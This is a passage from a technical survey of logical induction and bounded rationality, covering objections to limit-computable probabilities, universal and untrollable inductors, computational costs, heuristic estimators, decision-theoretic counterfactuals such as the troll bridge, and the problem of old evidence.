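Mercier and colleagues take the objection furthest. They think it is too quick to dismiss results about the limit with the quip that in the long run we are all dead, because statisticians rely on results about infinite samples all the time. But those results come with rates of convergence, and a sensible scientist trusts them on finite data only if the rate is reasonable. Limit-computable probabilities have no such rate. "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile," they write, and they conclude that a probability computable only in the limit is as useless as one that nobody can define at all.

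Their paper does not discuss logical induction. It ends by asking for a computable probability function that in some sense "learns *logically*". They don't want one that ignores how sentences bear on each other, because then there would be little point in using a logical language. They suggest looking for a middle ground among "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may be inconsistent. A reasoner would not have to know every theorem, but it would have to be able to draw simple conclusions:

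P(B | A, and A implies B) = 1.

A logical inductor comes close to this description. Its prices each day are fractions that a program can calculate, and many of the worlds that count as plausible that day are impossible. It also learns from theorems. For a fixed A and B, if the theory does not refute the condition, the conditional price of B tends to 1. The equation may fail on any particular day, because early prices may be incoherent.

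A variant described in *Universal Inductors*, a post that followed soon after the 2016 paper, removes this last defect. It starts from infinite strings of zeros and ones, in which each bit gives the truth value of one basic sentence. Each day the reasoner has a probability distribution over these strings, and the sequence of distributions has to be a logical inductor for a deductive process that releases nothing. One can reason about PA by conditioning the day-n distribution on the theorems of PA released by day n, or about ZFC by conditioning the same distribution on those of ZFC. Any string that makes A and "A implies B" true also makes B true, so the equation above holds exactly on every day when the condition has positive probability. The post states that universal inductors exist, by a construction like the one in the paper, but does not give the proofs.

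Timely learning answers the complaint about rates only in part. The complaint concerns reasoners who want the value of P∞(φ) and have to make do with an approximation of unknown quality, but for many purposes that value is the wrong thing to want. If the digits of π at the positions Ack(n,n) are as unpredictable as they seem, a day-n price of 10% for a 7 is far from its limit but exactly right for someone who has to bet that day. Timely learning and the theorem on frequencies are about prices of this kind, and they do not depend on how close the market is to P∞.

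But they too begin on a day that no general method can identify. Someone who reads a price of 10% on day 1,000 has no guarantee that day 1,000 is late enough. The mistake bound of the 2016 algorithm comes closest to a guarantee about finite stages. It limits how often the reasoner can be wrong in a particular way, but it doesn't show whether the reasoner is wrong in that way on a given day. So Mercier and colleagues have the kind of object they asked for, a computable probability that learns logically, but not the assurance that would satisfy their test for usefulness.

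### Perfected beliefs that fail the criterion

A stranger objection is that the beliefs the criterion leads to fail the criterion themselves. If one could use the limit P∞ as the price list every day from the start, a trader could exploit those prices. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves this for any price list that never changes, as long as the theory leaves enough sentences undecided.

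The simplest case uses the observation sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the theory has no axioms. There are 2^m strings of m bits. If their prices don't add up to $1, a trader can exploit that directly. If they do, at least one string costs 2^(−m) dollars or less. A trader goes through a list of all finite strings, one a day. Each day it sells what it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next string. Since prices never change, every sale returns $1, and the trader never risks more than that. When it reaches a 20-bit string that costs a millionth of a dollar, it buys about a million shares, which all pay out in some plausible world. The possible gain grows without bound as the strings get longer.

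A logical inductor is safe from this trader only because its prices keep moving, so the trader can't count on getting its dollar back. The criterion therefore governs how prices behave on the way to the limit, and P∞ itself fails it. This is not a contradiction, because the definition requires a computable sequence and P∞ isn't computable. But it is awkward evidence about what the criterion captures, because one would expect beliefs that nothing further could improve to pass a test of good reasoning most easily.

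The post attributes the problem to the definition of exploitation, which counts a gain in any plausible world, however improbable. It considers two stricter definitions. The first requires the worlds in which the trader's gains are unlimited to have a positive total probability. The second requires the trader's worth to grow towards infinity in some world, rather than just reach higher and higher peaks.

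Neither repair is enough alone. If we measure the probability of worlds by P∞, then by demand 8 the worlds whose observations look like tosses of a fair coin have positive probability. In almost all of these worlds, the trader above will at some time hold shares in each initial segment of the world's own string, at prices that tend to zero, so the peaks in its worth have no upper bound. A reply to the post sketches why the second repair fails. The trader follows the string that always continues with the cheaper bit, so a share in the first m bits costs at most 2^(−m) dollars. By spending 2^(−m) dollars on each initial segment of length m, it gets at least one share in each for less than a dollar in total. In the one world where this string is correct, every share pays, and the trader's worth grows for ever.

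Requiring both at once does let P∞ pass. A coherent price is the average payout over worlds, weighted by their probability, so no trade at those prices changes the trader's average worth. A trader that starts with a dollar and can't go into debt therefore has an average worth of exactly $1 every day. Its worth can't grow towards infinity in worlds with a total probability of even 1%, because the average would eventually exceed $1.

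### Meeting the criterion by foreknowledge

The criterion is defined relative to a deductive process, and a reasoner built for one particular process may not have to learn anything. For example, the theory of arithmetic with addition and order but no multiplication, unlike PA, proves or disproves every sentence, and a program can determine whether any given sentence is true. A deductive process for this theory could release, on day n, every true sentence of up to 2ⁿ symbols. A market that ignores this process could compute which sentences are true and price them at $1 and the rest at $0 from the first day.

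This market is a logical inductor relative to that process. A polynomial-time trader can't write a sentence of 2ⁿ symbols on day n once n is large, so from some day on it trades only in sentences that the process has already settled. The price of each of these sentences equals its payout. The market's prices never change, but the previous section's argument doesn't apply, because the process eventually settles every sentence.

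The same market fails at once if the process releases truths about fractions instead of whole numbers. "There is a smallest number" is true of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but false of the fractions, which continue below zero without end. The market's price for the sentence stays at $1 after the process has refuted it, so a trader can sell a share every day.

One proposal is therefore to apply the criterion to a method instead of a single sequence of prices. For every computable deductive process, the method must take the theorems released so far and produce prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Foreknowledge of the theorems is then useless, because they might come from any theory. The 2016 algorithm already meets this stronger condition, because the proof works for any computable deductive process. Reading the existence proof this way doesn't weaken it, and makes it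 clearer that the reasoner is learning.

The stronger form may also answer the objection about P∞. An unchanging price list can meet a weaker criterion than the original. But according to a still unpublished proof, mostly the work of Sam Eisenstat, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. If the proof holds up, the choice between the two definitions matters little for methods that have to learn, though both still allow a ruined day 23.

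*Universal Inductors* uses the word "universal" for something else, a single inductor from which one gets all the others by conditioning. It raises a question that bears on how much the criterion pins down. Any two of Solomonoff's universal semimeasures agree up to a constant factor, so it makes only a limited difference which one a reasoner uses. The post asks whether the limits of two universal inductors are related in the same way, that is, whether there is a positive ε such that

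P′∞(σ) > ε · P∞(σ)

for every finite string σ. If not, two reasoners could both meet the criterion perfectly and still differ by an unlimited factor in how seriously they take some hypotheses.

### A Bayesian whom nobody can troll

The twelve demands might also be met together for reasons unrelated to markets. The natural alternative is a reasoner that fixes its probabilities at the start and conditions on each theorem as it learns it. Such a reasoner can't know all the consequences of PA in advance, though it can obey the laws for "not", "and", "or" and "if", which a program can check. But Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* explains that someone who chooses the order in which the reasoner sees proofs can push its confidence in an independent sentence A up and down forever, without saying anything false.

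The troll needs a theorem B that the reasoner considers less than two-thirds likely if A is false. One always exists, because otherwise every theorem would have a conditional probability of at least 2/3 and every refutable sentence at most 1/3, so a program could again separate the two. Since B is a theorem, so is "A or B". When the reasoner conditions on "A or B", it discards the worlds in which both are false. These worlds make up more than a third of the probability of "not A" and none of the probability of A, so the odds on A rise by a factor of more than 1.5. Starting from 50%, ten such theorems raise the probability of A above 98%. To lower it again, the troll looks for theorems that are improbable if A is true and shows the reasoner proofs of "if A then B".

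Logical inductors don't have this problem, because their prices converge for every computable deductive process, including one that a troll has arranged. But they don't revise their prices by conditioning on theorems. Eisenstat found a prior that can be updated that way and still can't be trolled. Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

As in Demski's prior of 2012, a random process draws sentences, each with some positive probability μ(φ), and keeps, or "announces", the consistent ones. But here "consistent" means only that some assignment of truth values to the basic sentences makes them all true, which a program can check. When the reasoner sees a proof of φ, it conditions on φ being the next sentence announced, instead of merely on φ being true.

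This stops a troll from multiplying the odds by 1.5 indefinitely. However many theorems the reasoner has seen, the next one announced might be A itself, as long as A is still consistent with them. The probability of A therefore never falls below μ(A), and by the same reasoning it never rises above 1 − μ(not A) while not A is still consistent with them.

The probabilities also converge. The reasoner's beliefs depend only on which sentences the announcements so far rule out. The outcome of any finite series of future draws depends on finitely many questions of consistency, each of which is settled permanently after enough theorems. A is almost certain to be decided within some finite number of draws, so its probability converges too. If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is Demski's 2012 prior over PA, regardless of the order in which the theorems are announced.

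Demski's 2012 prior had already met demands 1, 2 and 6 without a market, and Eisenstat's adds exact conditioning on proofs. It otherwise achieves much less than a logical inductor. Its probabilities depend on what the theorems rule out, not on how often similar claims have been true. After proofs of a million digits of π, nothing leads it to assign a 10% chance to the next digit being a 7. Its probabilities also can't reflect that "prg(n)=0" and "prg(n)=1" exclude each other for large n until it receives a proof.

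## Since 2016: cheap reasoning and choosing what to think about

The 2016 algorithm does not meet demand 14, on efficiency, because it is far too slow to run. It also does not meet demand 15, on concentrating effort where it is useful for a decision, because nothing in it directs effort at one question instead of another.

### Where the time goes

The first use of computing time is running the traders. TradingFirm's list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, so some programs may run for n^100 steps on day n, which is 10^200 steps on day 100. Ordering the list carefully can delay such pairs, but they must appear eventually, so no fixed power of n limits the total number of steps.

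Budgeter then has to check every combination of truth values for the basic sentences involved. For k sentences there are 2^k combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 sentences, about 10^15 for 50 and about 10^90 for 300. It repeats this check for every trader and for many budgets. The number of sentences also keeps growing, because traders can introduce new ones each day and the theorems released so far add more.

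MarketMaker's search for prices takes even more computation. On day n it must find prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Suppose the firm's demand for a sentence changes by about one share when the price changes by a dollar. On day 10 the price must then be right to about a thousandth of a dollar, so there are about 1,000 candidate prices for one sentence and 10^30 combinations of prices for ten. MarketMaker goes through the 2^k combinations of truth values again for each combination of prices it checks.

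Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make their algorithm fast. They chose their definitions to keep the theory clear, and they point out that the running time isn't fully specified, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The criterion requires prices that no trader can exploit, but it doesn't require finding them by brute force, so much of this computation may be specific to the 2016 algorithm.

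### What every logical inductor must pay

Some of the long running time is unavoidable, because no logical inductor over a theory such as Peano arithmetic can calculate its day-n prices in time polynomial in n.

The sentence χₙ, which PA proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents", shows why. Traders normally can't exploit such sentences because their formulas must be continuous in the prices, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. But if the prices took only polynomial time to calculate, a trader could calculate the day's price of χₙ itself. Its formula could then be a constant, either "buy one share" or "sell one share", which counts as continuous. The trader would buy if the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents either way. By waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it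 would keep its risk below a dollar and exploit the market.

A market must therefore be slower than its traders. If "efficient" means polynomial time, demand 14 contradicts the logical induction criterion, so no algorithm can meet both. Posting the same prices for many days while computing the next list doesn't help, because the proof covers every market whose day-n prices take polynomial time.

This minimum is low, though. It rules out n^100 steps but not n^(log n), which for large n is far less than 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the waiting times have no computable upper bound, but otherwise leave open how running time trades off against the speed of convergence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two related gaps in the theory, which gives no estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task and no upper limit on what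 a reasoner with bounded resources can do.

A market can run faster if its traders are weaker. If the traders are limited to linear time, the market must take more than linear time, but it need not be slower than every polynomial. But it would lose some guarantees. For example, its prices might never reflect a pattern that takes quadratic time to write down.

For practical use, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest going further by choosing a limited subject and a modest collection of very fast traders, then finding roughly stable prices by gradient descent, the standard machine learning method of improving numbers in small steps. They are hopeful because Solomonoff's predictor, which combines many predictors and rewards the accurate ones, is uncomputable, yet practical methods that do the same often work well. In 2016 nobody had tested whether such methods would also work well for logical patterns.

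### When thinking has a price

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe a choice between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The only guidance from the standard theory of rational choice is to calculate the digit before choosing, which is probably impossible in practice.

Savage wanted a theory that weighs the benefit of a calculation against the effort it takes. Suppose the digit looks like a fair coin toss. Without the calculation, the agent's best choice is the certain 0.6. With it, the agent would get 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, or 0.8 on average. The calculation is therefore worth 0.2, and an agent who would give up more than that to avoid the effort should take the 0.6 without calculating.

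This reckoning also takes time, and so does deciding whether to do it. I. J. Good distinguished perfect, "type I" rationality from a "type II" rationality that allows for the time and effort that deliberation takes, as Russell and Subramanian recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They avoid the regress by comparing whole programs. The boundedly optimal program is the one that does best among all those a given machine can run, however it divides its time between thinking and acting. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that finding that program is generally hard.

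A logical inductor doesn't weigh how much time or computation its thinking takes. The agent in *Math for AI safety* that must judge whether another program will cooperate needs a good price for one sentence by a deadline. The inductor instead prices every sentence its traders trade, in an order that depends on the list of traders and the deductive process. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture could rearrange both to put number theory first, but then that person, not the inductor, would be choosing what to think about.

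Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that would investigate Goldbach's conjecture and use a partly trained inductor to estimate which other claims are likely to be related. Sometimes the program would decide that the best use of its time was to train the inductor further. They call these ideas purely speculative.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues begin with decisions instead of logical sentences. An agent faces a series of decision problems, each with finitely many options. In each round, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for following it.

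The standard of rationality is relative to a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. It has two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of estimate minus reward must be at most 0 in the limit.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the running total of reward minus promise in those tests must tend to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

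Suppose that in round t the agent can choose as its reward either the 2^t-th binary digit of π or a guaranteed payment, which alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed payment and promises exactly that amount. Following it always yields what it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least the guaranteed payment in every round. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, following it earns 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimates must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

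The estimates therefore average at least 0.55 in the limit, and by the first condition the rewards must too. Always taking the digit or always taking the payment would earn only 0.5 on average. To reach 0.55, the agent must take the digit when the payment is 0.4 and the payment when it is 0.6, except in a share of rounds that tends to zero.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account, and in every round it bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. In each round n, hypothesis i also gets an allowance, for example 1/(n·i²).

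No bidder can go into debt, so the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance. After a million rounds the allowances add up to less than 24, so the agent has overestimated by less than 0.000024 per round on average. Few of logical induction's guarantees apply at a definite time, as this one does.

Coverage holds because each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the winning bid but can't afford to win must therefore have lost its allowance in failed tests. But the wait for a test can be extremely long. Unless it wins something earlier, the tenth hypothesis needs more than 10^43 rounds to collect a total of 1, enough to back any promise. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) would cut this to about 2,600 rounds, but would raise the limit on average overestimation after a million rounds to about 0.0033.

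The auction requires little extra computation. The agent can admit new hypotheses arbitrarily slowly, so if each hypothesis takes about g(t) steps in round t, the agent takes g(t) times a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly. The factor is necessary because if the agent ran within the hypotheses' own time limit, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. A similar argument shows that a market must be slower than its traders, but here the construction's running time is almost as close to the minimum as possible.

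It can do so because an auction only has to find the highest bid, without computing prices that balance each other or searching through plausible worlds. For the same reason, nothing guarantees that the estimates are coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified condition could imply the coherence that logical inductors have.

If the agent can efficiently identify an option in each round t that gives a reward of at least Lₜ, its average reward in the limit is guaranteed to be at least the average of the Lₜ. This protects it in the long run from schemes that extract money, as demand 12 requires. If an option's rewards look random to programs about as fast as the agent, and a hypothesis can efficiently compute their mean, the agent receives at least that mean on average.

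The theory also covers problems that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option would know its own choice in advance, and would then have reason to choose the other option. The bounded agent avoids this contradiction. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent learns to choose that option in nearly every round. The set-up doesn't define rewards for options the agent doesn't choose.

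Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, since almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone is also possible.

As an answer to Savage, the theory is incomplete. It includes no penalty for thinking within the time limit. The agent also learns to maximise only the reward of the current round, so it would not learn to give up reward now for a calculation that becomes useful later. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that a different auction, with bids on combinations of decisions, might remove the restriction to the current round. They don't expect any theory to remove the dependence on long experience. They think no theory can determine how best to use ten hours on a particular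 computer for any given problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

### A quick estimate for one quantity

Mathematicians make such guesses, usually without a long record of similar bets. One common method is to multiply the probabilities of two events when we know nothing about how they are related. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) wanted to turn this method into an algorithm.

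For example, if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)² for x near N, the square of the chance that a single number is prime. That predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, where there are actually four. It also predicts that the number of pairs grows without limit, and a second assumption of independence then gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

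That probability of 1 accounts for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, which is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. For twin primes, all the known connections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Under demand 6, assigning a probability of 1 without a proof is dogmatic, but here a new argument can still overturn that probability.

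Fermat's last theorem shows how large a revision can be. The method predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers, including about three with a and b up to a million, but there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. That argument lowers the estimated probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0. For fourth powers, the estimate starts at 2.8%, and successive corrections change it to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%.

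Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Like a program that checks proofs, it doesn't look for arguments itself. Whoever supplies them decides what is worth thinking about, so an estimator could meet demand 14 while leaving demand 15 to someone else. They list six properties it should have, two of them only informally:

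1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
3. It respects proofs. For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments it receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference (informal).
5. Neither the order of the arguments nor their repetition matters.
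6. If no argument suggests that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y (informal).

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and we can prove nothing more about them. The midpoint rule then estimates AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) at 1/2 each. Those estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

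They deliberately do not require that more arguments always improve an estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse even though the estimator used it correctly.

As a test case, they propose having the estimator predict how often a circuit of simple logical operations outputs 1 on random inputs. Sampling works if the output is often 1, but it would take about 2^256 samples to tell a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512. Treating all the operations as independent is fast but inaccurate. In one circuit with three inputs it gives 30/64, or 47%, when the right answer is 25%, because two of the operations share an input. Keeping track of such connections helps, but their best general method for doing so often produces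 "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

Christiano and colleagues don't think logical induction solves their problem. A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone pointed out the argument from independence. It would give such arguments weight only after they had made good predictions. The researchers compare this to their own position, since mathematicians already trust such arguments from experience and are trying to understand why they work. They think logical induction might help to set standards for an estimator but is not a good estimator itself.

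The criticism is fair for a single conjecture that fits no pattern the inductor has learned. But researchers had proof that the twelve demands logical inductors meet can be met together. They had no such proof for the six properties, two of which had not yet been stated exactly.

Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it equals the true sum, 78. Before seeing any proofs, the estimator should expect its later estimate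 to be 90. Logical inductors obey a similar law about their future prices, but only with an error that shrinks over time.

An estimator could satisfy this principle merely by having a special rule for questions about its own output. Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied a more objective test, which requires the estimator's errors over a given collection of problems to average zero and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors.

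This turned out to be hard even for the narrow problem of estimating the expected product of several jointly normal quantities. They proved that computing an accurate estimator that is a linear combination of the predictors is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the settings of n switches that satisfy given conditions. They conjecture that computing an accurate estimator would remain infeasible without the restriction to linear combinations. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors, but the general case was open in 2024.

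## Since 2016: reasoning from false premises and crediting old evidence

Demand 16 requires reasonable answers to questions about impossible situations. Demand 17 requires that evidence a reasoner already has be able to support a new theory. Garrabrant and colleagues call the case of these two demands "interesting but unclear". Both depend on what a reasoner believes partway through its thinking, where the theorems about logical inductors are weakest.

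### If Fermat's last theorem were false

Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curve would not be modular. The theorem was proved in 1994, so in standard logic it is now just as correct to say that if the theorem were false, 1 would equal 2. Mathematicians still reason from false premises on purpose, because one way to disprove a conjecture is to work out its consequences.

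A logical inductor can answer such questions with conditional prices. Let ψ be "Fermat's last theorem is false", and suppose that it costs 10 cents before the proof. If "ψ, and some elliptic curve is not modular" costs 9.9 cents and "ψ, and 1=2" costs 0.01 cents, then the prices conditional on ψ are sensible: 99% for "some elliptic curve is not modular" and 0.1% for "1=2". Once the deductive process has refuted ψ, the prices of ψ and both conjunctions tend to 0. If the price of ψ is exactly 0, the definition in the 2016 paper gives every sentence a conditional price of 1, including both "1=2" and its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this value for convenience, but demand 16 was meant to exclude this kind of answer.

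The conditional price of φ given ψ is no more reliable when the price of ψ is slightly above 0. To bet that the conditional price is too low, a trader buys shares of "φ and ψ" and sells shares of ψ. After ψ is refuted, neither kind of share will pay out, so the trader's only income comes from selling ψ. A trader could earn as much without risk by selling ψ alone, and the criterion already keeps the total income from such sales finite. So a trader can't exploit the market through the conditional price, however wrong it is and however long it stays wrong.

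Conditioning on ψ provably gives a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added, but this doesn't help either, because the enlarged theory is contradictory. Once its deductive process has revealed the contradiction, no plausible world remains in which a trader could be rich, so every computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

The guarantees are much better for a series of premises that each look open when the question comes up. The inductor then reasons correctly even from the false ones, as long as it can't yet tell that they are false. For example, the premise on day n might be that the digit of π at position Ack(n,n) is a 7. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, about nine in ten of the premises are false, but the inductor's probability for the premise on day n still tends to 10%. By approximate coherence, so does its probability for "the digit is a 7 and is odd". Its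 conditional probability for "odd" given the premise therefore tends to 1, and that for "even" tends to 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect something similar for Fermat's last theorem. Until the process rules out the worlds where the theorem fails, the prices have to allow for those worlds, and if the proof takes a long time to arrive, the prices are probably reasonable. But no theorem guarantees this for a single premise. One could save the prices from before the proof and consult them afterwards, but there is no general rule for choosing the day, and prices from an early day may be absurd.

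### Actions the agent will not take

An agent that follows a fixed program has to reason from false premises whenever it makes a decision. If its program will output "left", then "the program outputs 'right'" is a refutable sentence, but to choose, the agent has to consider what would follow from it. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2015 that such questions are central to designing robust decision algorithms.

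Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows how conditional prices can mislead an agent. Each day the agent takes either 5 or 10 and gets a reward of 0.5 or 1 respectively. It calculates its expected reward conditional on each option from that day's prices, takes 5 if that looks better, and otherwise takes 10. One would expect it to learn to take 10, but with some logical inductors it takes 5 forever:

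1. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth. Its bets force the expected reward to about 0.5 conditional on taking 5, and to about 0 conditional on taking 10.
2. The agent compares the two and takes 5.
3. The bets conditional on 5 were accurate. Those conditional on 10 are void, because the agent did not take 10.
4. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same the next day.

Sam Eisenstat replied that this example has a remedy. "If the agent takes 10, the reward is 1" is easy to prove, so a market that obeys the laws for "and", "or" and "not" every day, and gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved so far, would have to get the conditional reward right. But the point of using a logical inductor is to handle decisions where the agent cannot prove such statements in time and has to learn from experience.

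Another remedy is to make the agent explore. If the price of "the agent takes 10" falls below 1%, the agent takes 10, and likewise for 5. Bets conditional on 10 are then no longer always void, the misleading trader loses money, and the agent learns to take 10 except in at most about 1% of rounds. However, an agent that makes many decisions and tries everything will eventually try something disastrous. Exploring can also teach it the wrong lesson, because the consequences of an unpredictable experiment may differ from those of a habit. Garrabrant illustrates this with a second reward, which, apart from a scaling factor, is

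(5 or 10, whichever the agent takes) + 100 × (price of "the agent takes 5").

The price on any given day is the same whichever option the agent takes, so 10 always looks 5 points better. The agent ends up almost always taking 10 and earns about 10 + 1 = 11 points a round. If it habitually took 5, it would earn about 5 + 99 = 104. For the same reason, the agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Its random defections score better because the opponent cannot foresee them, and the opponent then learns to expect defection.

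The second obstacle concerns information the agent would do better to ignore. Suppose a coin toss sets b to 0 or 1. The agent sees b, but a powerful predictor does not. The agent again chooses between 5 and 10 points, and if b is 1, it also gets up to 100 points, depending on how strongly the predictor expects that it would take 5 if b were 0. When b is 1, the agent's choice has no effect on what it would do if b were 0, so it takes 10. When b is 0, there is no bonus, so it takes 10 then too and always ends up with 10 points. An agent that takes 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1 gets 5 or 110 points, an average of 57.5. Before seeing b, the first agent would want to commit to that policy. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where players benefit from acting the same way whatever cards they hold.

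Updateless decision theory solves this problem for a Bayesian agent by having it go back to its prior and choose a policy for all possible observations at once. A logical inductor has no such prior. Garrabrant says that universal inductors were an attempt to supply one but do not work for this purpose. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses related questions and sketches conditions under which agents that use versions of updateless decision theory would keep their own properties over time.

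### The troll bridge

*Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski's account of Eisenstat's results, describes an agent whose reasoning leads it to reject a good action. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 points, and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will lose 10 points.

The agent gives probability 0 to everything that its theory refutes. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, and if its probability of staying is 0, it stays. This "chicken rule" prevents a consistent agent from proving in advance what it will do. Without the rule, the agent could reject a good action merely because it had proved that it would not take that action, since a false premise implies any disaster. When neither probability is 0, the agent takes the action with the higher expected value, or stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge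 only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, which can happen only if the agent's theory is inconsistent.

The agent can now prove that crossing is bad:

1. Suppose that the theory proves "if the agent crosses, it loses 10 points".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so the higher expected value cannot be the reason. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
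3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent does lose 10 points.
4. So the theory proves that if "crossing loses 10 points" has a proof, then crossing loses 10 points.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves that crossing loses 10 points.

The agent stays, although it could have crossed safely if its theory is consistent. It would stay even if an explosion took away only a millionth of a point, because it never weighs the risk that its theory is inconsistent. *Troll Bridge* states, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor eventually makes the same mistake. It may cross safely for a long time, then find this argument and stop crossing.

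One commenter defended a simpler agent that acts only on proofs. That agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good. It would then have proved its own consistency, and would therefore be inconsistent. Demski conceded that this might be sane for an agent that requires proof, but not for one that can take a calculated risk. He compared the probabilistic agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate but rejects it, reasoning that only bad players sacrifice their queens and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate.

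In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposed separating what an agent expects *conditional on* crossing from what it thinks *would* happen if it crossed. The two expectations should agree in real situations, because anyone can run a Dutch book against an agent for whom they differ in practice. But if the agent doesn't calculate the second from the first, it can still think that crossing would earn 10 points even under the supposition in step 1. It might then cross for a good reason, so step 2 fails, the agent never proves that crossing is bad, and both expectations can stay at 10. Demski had not yet constructed such an agent.

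### Glymour's problem and Garber's answer

The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayes' theorem gives Einstein's theory no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Let e be the anomaly and T the theory. Astronomers were already certain of e, so Pr(e) = 1 and Pr(e | T) = 1. Therefore

Pr(T | e) = Pr(T) × Pr(e | T) / Pr(e) = Pr(T).

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) separates two questions. The first is why we still regard Mercury's orbit as good evidence today. Garber thinks we can answer this by asking how much the evidence would raise our confidence if we did not already know it. The second is how it could have raised Einstein's confidence at the time. Garber answers that Einstein learned that his theory implied the anomaly. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this from the start, so Garber hoped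 that an account of how people learn logical facts would solve the problem. Richard Jeffrey had a similar hope in the same year.

Garber treats "T entails e" as a sentence with no internal structure, in a small language made for the problem. His one special rule is that anyone certain of both T and "T entails e" must be certain of e. A reasoner can then be unsure whether T entails e and still be coherent. In his example, e has probability 1, T and "T entails e" each have probability 0.4, and the probability that both are true is 0.3. Discovering the entailment raises the probability of T from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

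The example shows only that old evidence can support a theory. If the probability of both being true were 0.1, which Garber's rule also allows, the same discovery would lower the probability of T to 0.25. Glymour agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence was what mattered, but he thought that the interesting question was what kind of connection it had to be, and that degrees of belief were at best a by-product.

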